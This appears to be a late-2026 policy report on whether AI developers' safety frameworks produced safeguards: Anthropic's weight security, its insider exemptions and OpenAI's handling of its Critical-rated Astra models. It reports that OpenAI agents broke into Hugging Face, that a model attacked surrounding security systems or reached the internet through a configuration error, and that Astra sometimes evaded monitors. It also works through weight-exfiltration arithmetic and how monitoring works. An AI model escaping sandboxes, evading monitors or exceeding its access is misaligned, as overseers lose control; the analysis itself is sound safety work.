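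These figures don't apply to everyone who used the model, because Anthropic has disclosed a gap in the classifiers' coverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The safeguard reached these users eleven months late if Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but about five months early if no model crossed it until September 2026.

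## Weight security: what was added and what was exempted

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with its new classifiers on May 22, 2025, it also activated the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had added many protections against theft by then, but it had also narrowed the standard eight days earlier.

### What the standard required

Anthropic's May 2025 policy required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers, and state-sponsored hackers who attack many organisations at once with familiar methods. The policy did not require the same protection against a state that targeted Anthropic specifically, because the company expected tests to confirm that a model at this level would add little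 to such a state's ability to do harm. The model would be dangerous mainly because it helps novices, so a government with its own weapons scientists would have little use for it.

To show that it met the standard, Anthropic had to follow recognised security frameworks and map the ways a thief could reach the weights. It also had to plan audits and document how partners that host its models would meet the same requirements. It was largely free to choose the specific controls.

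The first version of the policy, from September 2023, was more concrete. Staff were to access the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, computers were to run only approved software, and sensitive actions were to require more than one person. Anthropic also promised a fuller list of measures once RAND had published its study of weight security. RAND published the study in May 2024, but Anthropic had still not published the list when it rewrote the standard that October.

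The rewrite was more precise about which attackers Anthropic had to stop, and it relied less on a fixed list of controls, which may lead a company to spend money on the wrong ones. But it gave outsiders fewer specific promises to check. In its launch report, Anthropic said that outside auditors had reviewed its initial design and suggested important improvements, but it gave no details. It was also still working to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

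### The main additions

Anthropic described four of its more than 100 controls in detail. In its launch report it calls all of the controls new, but in its shorter announcement it says only that its approach "involves" them. The difference matters because Anthropic had said in October 2024 that many of its planned security measures were already in place.

The first of the four controls is two-person approval. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person to approve the request. The permission expires automatically. A hacker therefore can't reach the weights by taking over just one employee's account.

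Anthropic also restricted its staff's computers to a list of approved software. If an employee opens a malicious file, the program inside it will not start because it is not on the list. Together with monitoring software, this stops less sophisticated malware.

Anthropic now reviews changes to its most sensitive code more strictly. Some changes need additional reviewers, each must carry a cryptographic signature, and a designated team is responsible for the most important parts of that code. These rules make it harder for an attacker to slip harmful code into the systems that store or protect the weights. To avoid slowing its engineers, Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes.

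The most unusual control, an egress bandwidth control, limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Anthropic called its version preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time, until even a thief who had broken into much of the company's network would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed.

### Why a limit on outbound data slows a thief

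The limit works because model weights are enormous and most of what a model sends to its users is tiny. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but suppose a model has one trillion weights and stores each in two bytes. The file is then two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the time needed to steal it is

time = size of the file ÷ speed of the connection.

Suppose also that security staff have a 20 percent chance each day of noticing the unusual traffic. The thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is then 0.8 raised to the number of days the copying takes.

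| Limit on outbound data | Time to copy the weights | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | More than 99% |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 66% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 2% |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | Practically zero |

The strictest limit in the table, one megabit per second, still allows about 30,000 tokens of text per second, at roughly four bytes per token. Anthropic can therefore make the weights very hard to steal without cutting off customers, although a large cluster that serves many people needs a higher limit.

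A thief can improve these odds by compressing the weights. Storing each weight in half a byte makes the model slightly worse but cuts the file to a quarter of its size. At 10 megabits per second, copying it would then take under five days, and the chance of finishing unnoticed would rise from 2 percent to about 36 percent. A thief who found several network exits, each with its own limit, could also copy different parts of the file at the same time. These limits don't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of a data centre.

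To set such a limit, a company must first find out which data normally leaves its systems and why. Anthropic found that this work also helped staff detect and respond to attacks. It called the control a "forcing function" for that work, and later used the same phrase for the whole RSP.

### Which additions the policy explains

Two-person approval is the control least attributable to the RSP. Anthropic described it in a blog post in July 2023, two months before it published the policy and in the same month as the White House pledges. In its 2025 launch report, Anthropic also mentioned its "continued use" of the control, so the system was not entirely new when ASL-3 took effect. The policy may still have sped up the introduction of the automated version, since a company can recommend a control long before requiring it for every request.

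Approved-software lists and stricter code review are harder to attribute to the RSP. Anthropic described them, along with two-person approval, as best practices that other security-conscious organisations had already established. It would probably have adopted them eventually without an RSP. But it could have waited until it was larger or had suffered a break-in, and the 2023 policy had already called for approved software and cryptographic signatures. The policy therefore probably affected when Anthropic adopted these controls more than whether it did.

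The limit on outbound data is the safeguard most likely to have resulted from the RSP. Anthropic considered it more specific to protecting weights than the other controls, and Karnofsky says the push for ASL-3 security certainly led to more work on it. He also thinks Anthropic would probably have met the less demanding reading of the standard without the limit. If so, the limit makes more sense as an attempt to meet the stricter reading, which Anthropic ruled out just before launch. Under that reading, even skilled employees with authorised access must be unable to steal the weights.

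Companies also have a commercial reason to tighten security, since none wants a rival to steal its main product, but this does not always lead them to protect the weights in particular. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and vetted its staff more thoroughly because it feared corporate espionage. It reportedly moved faster after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. But OpenAI's complaint was that DeepSeek had trained its model on ChatGPT's answers, which a rival can do as a customer, without access to the weights.

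### The share of staff working on security

A former member of Anthropic's security team recalls in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that in 2022 the team consisted of two people, both part-time. By May 2024, eight months after the first RSP, Anthropic reported having about 8 percent of its employees in "security-adjacent areas" and expected the share to grow. A year later it reported 5.2 percent in "security and security-adjacent roles".

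Anthropic has not explained how it arrived at either figure, so the fall of almost three percentage points may be partly due to a change in counting. An engineer who spends a few hours a week on security, for example, could be "working on" a security-adjacent area without having a security role. The 2025 wording covers at least as much as the 2024 wording, so a narrower subject does not explain the fall.

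A security team can also grow while its share of staff falls. If, for illustration, Anthropic had 500 employees in 2024 and 1,000 in 2025, the two percentages would mean 40 security staff and then 52, an increase of 30 percent. The team would have shrunk only if total headcount grew by less than about 54 percent, and a young company that is hiring quickly can easily exceed that.

The 2025 figure, 5.2 percent, was just inside the range of 5 to 10 percent that Anthropic expected the standard to require. The policy may have stopped the share from falling further while the rest of the company expanded. The figure could equally be a coincidence, since the range was only approximate and Anthropic was free to decide which jobs were security-adjacent. Anthropic had expected in 2024 that security would become a steadily larger part of the company under the RSP, but it did not. Karnofsky still credits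 the policy with more aggressive hiring and investment in security, which could be true if the company as a whole was growing even faster.

### The exemption for insiders

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2 of its policy, which reduced the protection the standard required against the company's own employees. This was the second time Anthropic had narrowed the standard.

| Version | Outside attackers | Anthropic's own staff |
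|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Non-state attackers, with "some defense" against states | A strengthened insider-threat programme |
| October 2024 | Most non-state attackers, and state-sponsored hackers who do not target Anthropic specifically | "Most insider risk", except from highly sophisticated insiders whom a state has compromised |
| May 2025 | Unchanged | Only insiders with no access to systems that process the weights |

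Anthropic defined the exempted employees, whom it called "sophisticated insiders", by their access rather than their skill. The term includes anyone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. It would therefore cover a new engineer who could request access for an afternoon, but not a skilled hacker in the marketing department who couldn't.

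Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to the exemption the day after Claude Opus 4 came out. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees it covered, and the company had not explained what "systems that process model weights" meant. On a natural reading, the exemption might cover a large share of the technical staff.

Greenblatt also argued that protection against outsiders depends on protection against insiders. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account or computer. If an employee could steal the weights, a gang that controlled that employee's computer might be able to steal them too, yet Anthropic still promised to stop such gangs. Staff would also lose an easy way to judge their company's security, which is to ask whether they could steal the weights themselves.

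According to Greenblatt, Anthropic considered the change minor and defended it by arguing that theft was not a large part of the danger at this level. The CBRN threshold concerned amateurs, and an amateur who needs a chatbot's help is unlikely to have an accomplice inside an AI company. The same security standard also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, and Anthropic argued that the risks there did not depend on theft either.

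Greenblatt had some sympathy for the argument about amateurs but pointed out that a thief might take the weights for money and then let them spread. The argument about AI research seemed weaker, because a less careful competitor would want to steal a model that speeds up research. The ASL-3 standard also had to be adequate for every model up to the ASL-4 thresholds, including models that could be far more capable than Claude Opus 4.

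The timing made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic had been breaking its own policy, which required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. If the protections had already met the old standard, Anthropic had little reason to change it just before launch. Greenblatt also offered innocent explanations. Anthropic might have used temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, found a problem in a late security review, or reached its decision about the model only after changing the policy.

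No public evidence shows that Anthropic broke the policy. The change may instead have settled a disagreement that Karnofsky describes among staff over which reading of the standard was right. Anthropic had to choose as the launch approached, and it chose the reading it could meet. On this account, the change corrected careless wording, but it also removed the more difficult requirement just when it would have applied.

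Anthropic's defence has a similar weakness. The argument about amateurs is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in October 2024, when the company promised to deal with most insider risk. Seven months later the deadline was close, but nothing about amateurs had changed.

The exemption did not remove any of the new controls. Two-person approval, which is mainly meant to restrain the employees Anthropic had just exempted, stayed in force. Anthropic promised to keep improving its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels, but dropped its obligation to show that they were good enough. Greenblatt did not think weaker security for Claude Opus 4 was a disaster in itself, and he considered other developers' security commitments worse. He was more worried that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for so much.

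### Staff at cloud companies

A later dispute showed how much still depended on who counted as an "insider". Claude runs partly in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong pointed out that people at these companies have physical access to machines that hold the weights. All three also have an interest in competing AI models.

Anthropic had promised to stop corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that if senior executives at a cloud company ordered such a team to take the weights, little would prevent it. The exemption for insiders would not apply, because most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees. The exemption for about ten non-state groups with state-level resources would not apply either, because people who already control the building that holds the weights don't need the new hacking methods that define those groups.

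An Anthropic employee replied that this threat was outside the policy, and that people with authorised access at a partner company counted as insiders. The employee cited a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The employee said the standard was meant to keep the weights from individuals and small groups of terrorists, and that stopping most opportunistic attackers was enough to do this. The employee added that the standard needed to do less about people who can reach a company's weights, because the company has its own reasons to limit and vet them.

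Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and none had read the policy that way. They had imagined an exemption for perhaps 50 to 100 people, while Habryka estimated that the employee's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000. The policy's text partly supports Habryka, because it required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even on a partner's machines. Anthropic also required those partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, code review by several people and a record of who had access. These controls help against one dishonest technician, but much less if the partner's executives are behind the theft.

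The attack is improbable. Another participant in the debate called it absurd, because Microsoft would risk criminal charges and its reputation. Habryka estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and thought it reasonable for Anthropic not to defend against it. The complaint was that Anthropic had appeared to promise that defence. The employee agreed to push for clearer wording in the next version.

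The employee's last argument is also a problem for supporters of if-then commitments. If Anthropic can leave its most trusted staff out of the standard because it has business reasons to watch them anyway, then those business reasons, rather than the RSP, protect the weights from them.

### What the focus on weights displaced

Karnofsky thinks the limit on outbound data is a pretty good bet, though he accepts that others could disagree. But he worries that the focus on weights may have displaced "unsexy" work, the many small improvements that make every kind of break-in harder.

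In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A limit on outbound data strict enough to make stealing two terabytes take half a year would still let one megabyte of messages out in eight seconds. Training methods and passwords also fit in small files, and a thief who has them may be able to do nearly as much damage as one who has the weights.

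A commitment can therefore speed up one safeguard while delaying another. If the engineers who built the outbound limits would otherwise have been fixing ordinary weaknesses, the RSP delayed those fixes. Karnofsky presents this as a worry and does not name a delayed fix. The extra hiring he credits to the policy may have made up for some of the lost work.

### RAND's security levels and the position in late 2026

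RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) provides an outside scale for judging Anthropic's progress on weight security. It defines five levels by the attackers a developer should be able to stop at each one.

| RAND level | Attackers a developer should be able to stop | Nearest Anthropic standard |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | ASL-2 |
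| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders | ASL-3, apart from the exempted insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | ASL-4, which Anthropic never fully defined |
| SL5 | The same states' highest-priority operations | None |

The step from SL3 to SL4 is so hard because the attacker changes from a criminal business to a government. Criminals want a profit and will usually move on if a target is too expensive to attack. A government can spend years on one target, find new flaws in widely used software, and recruit or threaten employees. Against a government, the exemption for insiders becomes a serious gap, because a state that can't break in from outside may be able to persuade someone who already has access.

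The defences also interfere with research much more than a list of approved software does. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied security at both Anthropic and OpenAI, lists some of them in Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. The companies would have to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Each measure would slow the development of new models.

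Anthropic does not appear to have moved far beyond its 2025 position. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes that rating to two unnamed people, but Rosen gave a similar judgement on the record, saying that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates leading developers slightly higher, describing their security as broadly equivalent to SL3.

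According to Mehta, Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its security was still not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against government-backed hackers who use advanced techniques. In May 2025, the company had excluded both groups from the threats its ASL-3 standard covered.

This matters more now because the original reason for ignoring states no longer holds. In 2025 Anthropic could argue that a model which helped novices would add little to a government's power. But according to Mehta, US officials have since revealed that Anthropic and OpenAI developed software that can break some of the encryption protecting banks, communications and national security information. A hostile government would have good reason to steal a model with that ability.

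Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A more recent RAND report on the government's role also questions whether voluntary security commitments are enough when companies compete, though it warns that overly strict rules could hold back innovation and shut out small firms.

Anthropic has shown that it will accept some delay for security. On November 30, 2026, it postponed its next model by six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said the company could wait longer if its progress by January was unsatisfactory. Six weeks is enough to close known gaps and tighten access to the weights, but Karnofsky thought Anthropic might have to pause for years to keep out state-backed attackers.

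## What other developers built, with and without a threshold

If the promises made Anthropic build safeguards, similar promises should have had similar effects on other developers. A developer's protections should be strongest in the fields where it has set capability thresholds, and they should be ready by the time a model crosses one. OpenAI is the best test case because it has had a safety framework for almost as long as Anthropic, and in September 2026 it released a model that had reached the highest level in that framework.

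### What OpenAI promised

AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, dates the first version of OpenAI's framework to December 18, 2023, three months after Anthropic's first RSP. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two thresholds in each of three fields. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger of severe harm significantly worse, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

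| Field | What a High model can do | What OpenAI requires at High | What a Critical model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Help people with basic technical training make a known weapon | Security controls, and protection against misuse before release | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them | The same, plus protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems |
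| AI self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Security controls | Automate AI research completely |

In all three fields, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet said what those safeguards would be. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Anthropic had withdrawn a similar promise about defining ASL-4 two weeks before OpenAI published this one.

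OpenAI also allows itself to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

### Biological safeguards in 2025

In June 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the company's plan at the time, which was to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls. Under OpenAI's framework, staff were to start on safeguards once a model looked likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal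 finding. Supporters of if-then commitments hope for this kind of early start.

Google DeepMind took similar precautions the same year. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported tighter security, controls on how people could use the models, and real-time monitoring.

The timing of the safeguards can't separate the effect of the promises from the effect of alarm at the test results, partly because the promises were so similar. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and Anthropic's CBRN threshold both concern help for people with only a basic technical background. Comparing the two companies therefore can't show what either would have done without its promise.

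Meta and xAI don't clearly provide the missing contrast. Bengio and colleagues name neither among the developers that added these safeguards, although both had published frameworks by the end of 2025. In METR's tally, Meta's framework had all five of the main elements and xAI's did not. But even a complete framework would not by itself have required Meta to act as OpenAI did, because an if-then commitment requires nothing new until a model is dangerous enough. Meta's absence would count against the commitments only if its models had reached the same level by then.

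### Cybersecurity before the Critical rating

OpenAI also started early on cybersecurity. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, reported in December that the company was preparing as if new models could reach the High threshold. It was training models to respond safely to harmful requests, adding several layers of protection, and setting up an advisory group that included experienced cyber defenders. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity about two months later, in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

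OpenAI strengthened these protections with each launch. For GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that look for signs of cyber abuse in the model's internal activity, and used automated attackers to search for universal jailbreaks. It rated the model High, so the framework allowed a release with High safeguards. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the Trump administration had asked for a staggered release with approval for each customer, although no threshold in OpenAI's framework required this.

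In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The framework already required protection against misbehaving models at the High cyber threshold, but only for large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring had concentrated on internal use and the most advanced training runs, and had not covered all the training and other work in which models used tools. A threshold can draw attention to one source of danger while leaving another unaddressed, as Karnofsky feared the focus on weights had done at Anthropic.

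### Which safeguards the threshold explains

On August 7, within weeks of the break-in, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra had not taken part in the break-in, and the announcement gave OpenAI a second reason to act. Its responses to the two events overlapped, but its own accounts make it possible to tell which event prompted some of the measures.

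| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, isolated risky work from the internet, and extended monitoring to more training and testing | The break-in |
| From August 7 | Monitored every use of Astra with tools, strengthened the encryption and protection of its weights, and paused work on it that did not meet the new rules | Possible Critical rating |
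| Until August 28 | Held back its largest planned training run | Both |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protection against cyber misuse and with limits on advanced hacking work | Critical rating |
| September 20 to October 1 | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| September 28 | Announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not meet the company's standards |

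The difference is clearest in monitoring. OpenAI now requires it whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. After August 7, it also required staff to monitor Astra whenever the model used tools for any purpose. OpenAI adopted the broader rule, which also covers less capable models, as part of a general tightening after the break-in. It added the Astra rule because of the model's suspected Critical rating.

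Detectors that use little compute check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which review the model's actions and reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system pages staff. OpenAI expects those staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimated that the system added about 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it monitored, close to the extra compute that Anthropic's first practical classifiers needed.

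OpenAI accepted these burdens under heavy outside pressure. Florida had sued it in June, and the break-in had made its weaknesses public. By then it also had legal reasons to follow its own rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explaining how its practices matched California's law and the European Code of Practice. It described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation for those practices. If OpenAI had ignored its Critical threshold in August, it would have risked legal trouble as well as embarrassment, so the law partly explains its response.

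### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own experts asked the model to attack widely used software and gave it almost no guidance. Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found new flaws in a well-protected operating system and used one to gain full control within 12 hours.

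Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting real flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical threshold concerns well-protected systems, so a company that wanted to avoid declaring it met could have cited these failures.

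OpenAI did not judge its model safe, which counts against the fear that developers will always find a way to do so. Its announcement on August 7 is stronger evidence than Anthropic's similar decision about Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because OpenAI had not yet finished its safeguards. Anthropic's decision was easier, since its classifiers were ready. But OpenAI made its announcement a few weeks after the break-in, when an optimistic judgement would have been unusually hard to defend.

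### The promise to halt development

The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements, but let some training and evaluation that met them continue. On August 18, a significant number of projects were still on hold.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development" depends on how strictly one reads it. Read strictly, it means stopping all development until OpenAI has a complete standard for Critical models. OpenAI's conduct fits a looser reading, under which it can write new requirements quickly and continue with whatever already meets them. The promise was also loose enough to allow this, because the framework did not require OpenAI to publish the new standard or get outside approval for it.

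A breach is harder to show because OpenAI had already judged its safeguards sufficient by the time it formally declared Astra Critical. In August it had said only that it could not rule out a Critical rating. On September 1 it announced both the rating and its conclusion that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The framework did require extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecast would reach Critical, and the August measures were at least a serious attempt to provide them.

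OpenAI had expected to update the framework in time but did not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on August 18, eleven days after the first warning about Astra. OpenAI was still using the 2025 definition of Critical when it released Astra on September 3. Both leading developers therefore promised to prepare for their highest levels in advance, but neither specified the full requirements before a model reached or approached those levels.

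Anthropic then dropped its obligation to meet the ASL-4 standard, while OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks and built more protection. This fits the view that companies keep promises that aren't too hard to keep. OpenAI could strengthen monitoring and refusals in weeks, whereas Karnofsky thought Anthropic might need years to protect its weights from a determined state. The threshold seems to have led OpenAI to do more in August, but it had not made the company finish Critical safeguards before OpenAI had a model that needed them.

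OpenAI has started earlier in biology. In September 2026 it was preparing for the Critical threshold although Astra was still below the company's provisional warning marks in all four current tests. It had introduced three of those tests with Astra, using unpublished laboratory data, and was developing four detailed scenarios of how an expert might misuse a future model. It had also held a two-day meeting with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to discuss the danger. Much of this work concerns how to recognise the danger rather than how to block it.

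### What protected Astra at launch

Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added classifiers that can stop suspicious activity, stricter limits for accounts that seem risky, and monitoring across several conversations. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. OpenAI warned that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to hacking.

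The company also had to protect outsiders from Astra itself. In a simulation based on the July evaluation, researchers gave models very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but models may behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to.

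OpenAI did let outsiders test the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, examined two versions with safeguards and others without them. The scores OpenAI published from this work mainly describe what Astra could do with the production classifiers off. The 91.5 percent refusal rate comes from OpenAI's own tests. Outsiders can therefore be more confident that the model was dangerous without safeguards than that the safeguards were adequate.

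### GPT-6.1 Astra and decisions without a written line

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it was delaying another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

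The framework can partly explain this decision. It requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks of a Critical model, including the risk that the model will act harmfully without instructions. But it does not specify how much unauthorised action is too much, so someone at OpenAI had to decide. The same evidence might have led another company to release the model with closer monitoring. Beaumont also notes that the announcement came amid an industry push to slow down, one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

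A threshold had less to do with the pause that began eight days earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI's monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to reach the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and closed the gap. It was responding to what the model had done and didn't need a capability test to establish that the model was dangerous.

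OpenAI described the resulting system on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before staff use the model outside the research environment, and another before public release. According to EconoTimes, researchers now train models without live internet access, in isolated environments that teams of models test by trying to escape. If a job has to be halted, a control system can cut off the research model in 35 seconds or less. The most advanced research models also stop if the control system becomes unavailable. OpenAI acknowledged that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases.

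Many of these safeguards came before the rules that describe them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, proposed requiring developers to set out a structured safety argument before continuing any major training run of this kind. OpenAI was still working on a framework to formalize the practice. Under an if-then commitment, the written requirement is supposed to come first and the safeguard later.

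A sceptic can fairly take this as evidence that a company will build expensive protections it hadn't specifically promised. But OpenAI built many of them only after its agents had attacked another company. Supporters claim that commitments make developers build safeguards earlier, and in this case a real incident prompted protections that no earlier written requirement had.

By mid-November OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. It also rated the model High in AI self-improvement, but this added no new requirements, because at that level the framework requires only High security controls, which the biology and cybersecurity ratings already required. Crossing a threshold leads to a new safeguard only if the company has tied that threshold to a safeguard it doesn't already have.

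### Fields without a threshold

Safeguards can also be compared across fields within OpenAI. If thresholds lead developers to build safeguards, OpenAI's should be stronger in biology and cybersecurity, which have thresholds, than in fields without them.

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra are stronger in some respects where its framework sets a threshold. The most elaborate ones concern biological, chemical and cyber misuse, and OpenAI prepared an internal report on whether they were good enough, as the framework requires. It also restricted access to advanced hacking help in a way that it did not for most other subjects. But the model also improved where the framework sets no threshold. It refused most jailbreak attempts on violence, as well as on biology and hacking, and did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six of OpenAI's tests for younger users, with some of the largest gains on eating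 disorders.

The improvement was even clearer for prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. In OpenAI's tests of these indirect attacks, the share that Astra resisted rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent, so successful attacks fell from 377 in every 10,000 to 21. The framework has no threshold for prompt injection, but businesses that let agents handle their email and files have an obvious reason to want protection against it, so commercial pressure can produce this kind of safeguard.

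The thresholds may not have caused the stronger treatment of biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that are severe, plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to repair. A company would probably guard most heavily against such dangers even without a framework. The selection problem therefore applies to which dangers a company chooses to cover, as well as to which companies choose to adopt a framework.

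Nuclear weapons nearly avoid the problem. They are plainly severe, but OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological risks from its main categories in 2025, partly because it could not study them fully without classified information. It still trains models to refuse dangerous questions about building such weapons and tests whether they do, but its account of Astra's most demanding safeguards covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. This gives the supporters some evidence, but it is weaker because nuclear weapons are also much harder to make. Fissile material is scarce and tightly controlled, so a chatbot's answer adds less to the danger.

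### Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material

The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after removing cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

The filter therefore doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Moonshot accepted this loss of ability, but the new model was still much better at hacking than the previous one, having lost only about a sixth of its improvement.

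Moonshot was not among the twelve developers whose frameworks METR listed in December 2025. Unless it made a commitment later, no published if-then promise required the filter. This is good evidence that a developer can give up some performance for safety without such a promise, but weaker evidence that a threshold would have made no difference. A company with a strict cyber threshold might have had to remove more or keep the weights private.

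Moonshot published the weights in early November. That choice rules out most of the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on, because anyone who downloads the weights, like a thief who stole them, can run the model without classifiers and has no account for the developer to suspend.

Removing dangerous material from the training data is one of the few protections that stay with a model wherever it is run. Another approach, unlearning, tries to remove knowledge a model has already acquired, but Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have reversed this by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. They found evidence that filtering the original data lasts better. But it is hard to catch every dangerous document, and filtering seems to work better against complex abilities such as weapons development than against simple bad behaviour. Hacking skills are also hard to filter out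 because a model that is very good at writing code already has many of the skills an attacker needs.

A table that compared developers by whether they used misuse classifiers would therefore be unfair to those that publish weights. Moonshot would score zero even though it built a safeguard. Treating all safeguards as equal would also be a mistake, because a filter that removes a sixth of an improvement is not equivalent to a system that stops most attacks. For open weights, it is more useful to compare how much dangerous ability remains after a competent person has tried to restore it.

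### Copying and the size of the company

Developers learn from one another's frameworks as well as from their own tests. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's RSP, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. OpenAI has also been working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. This would make future safeguards easier to compare, but it would also make the companies that adopt the scale more alike.

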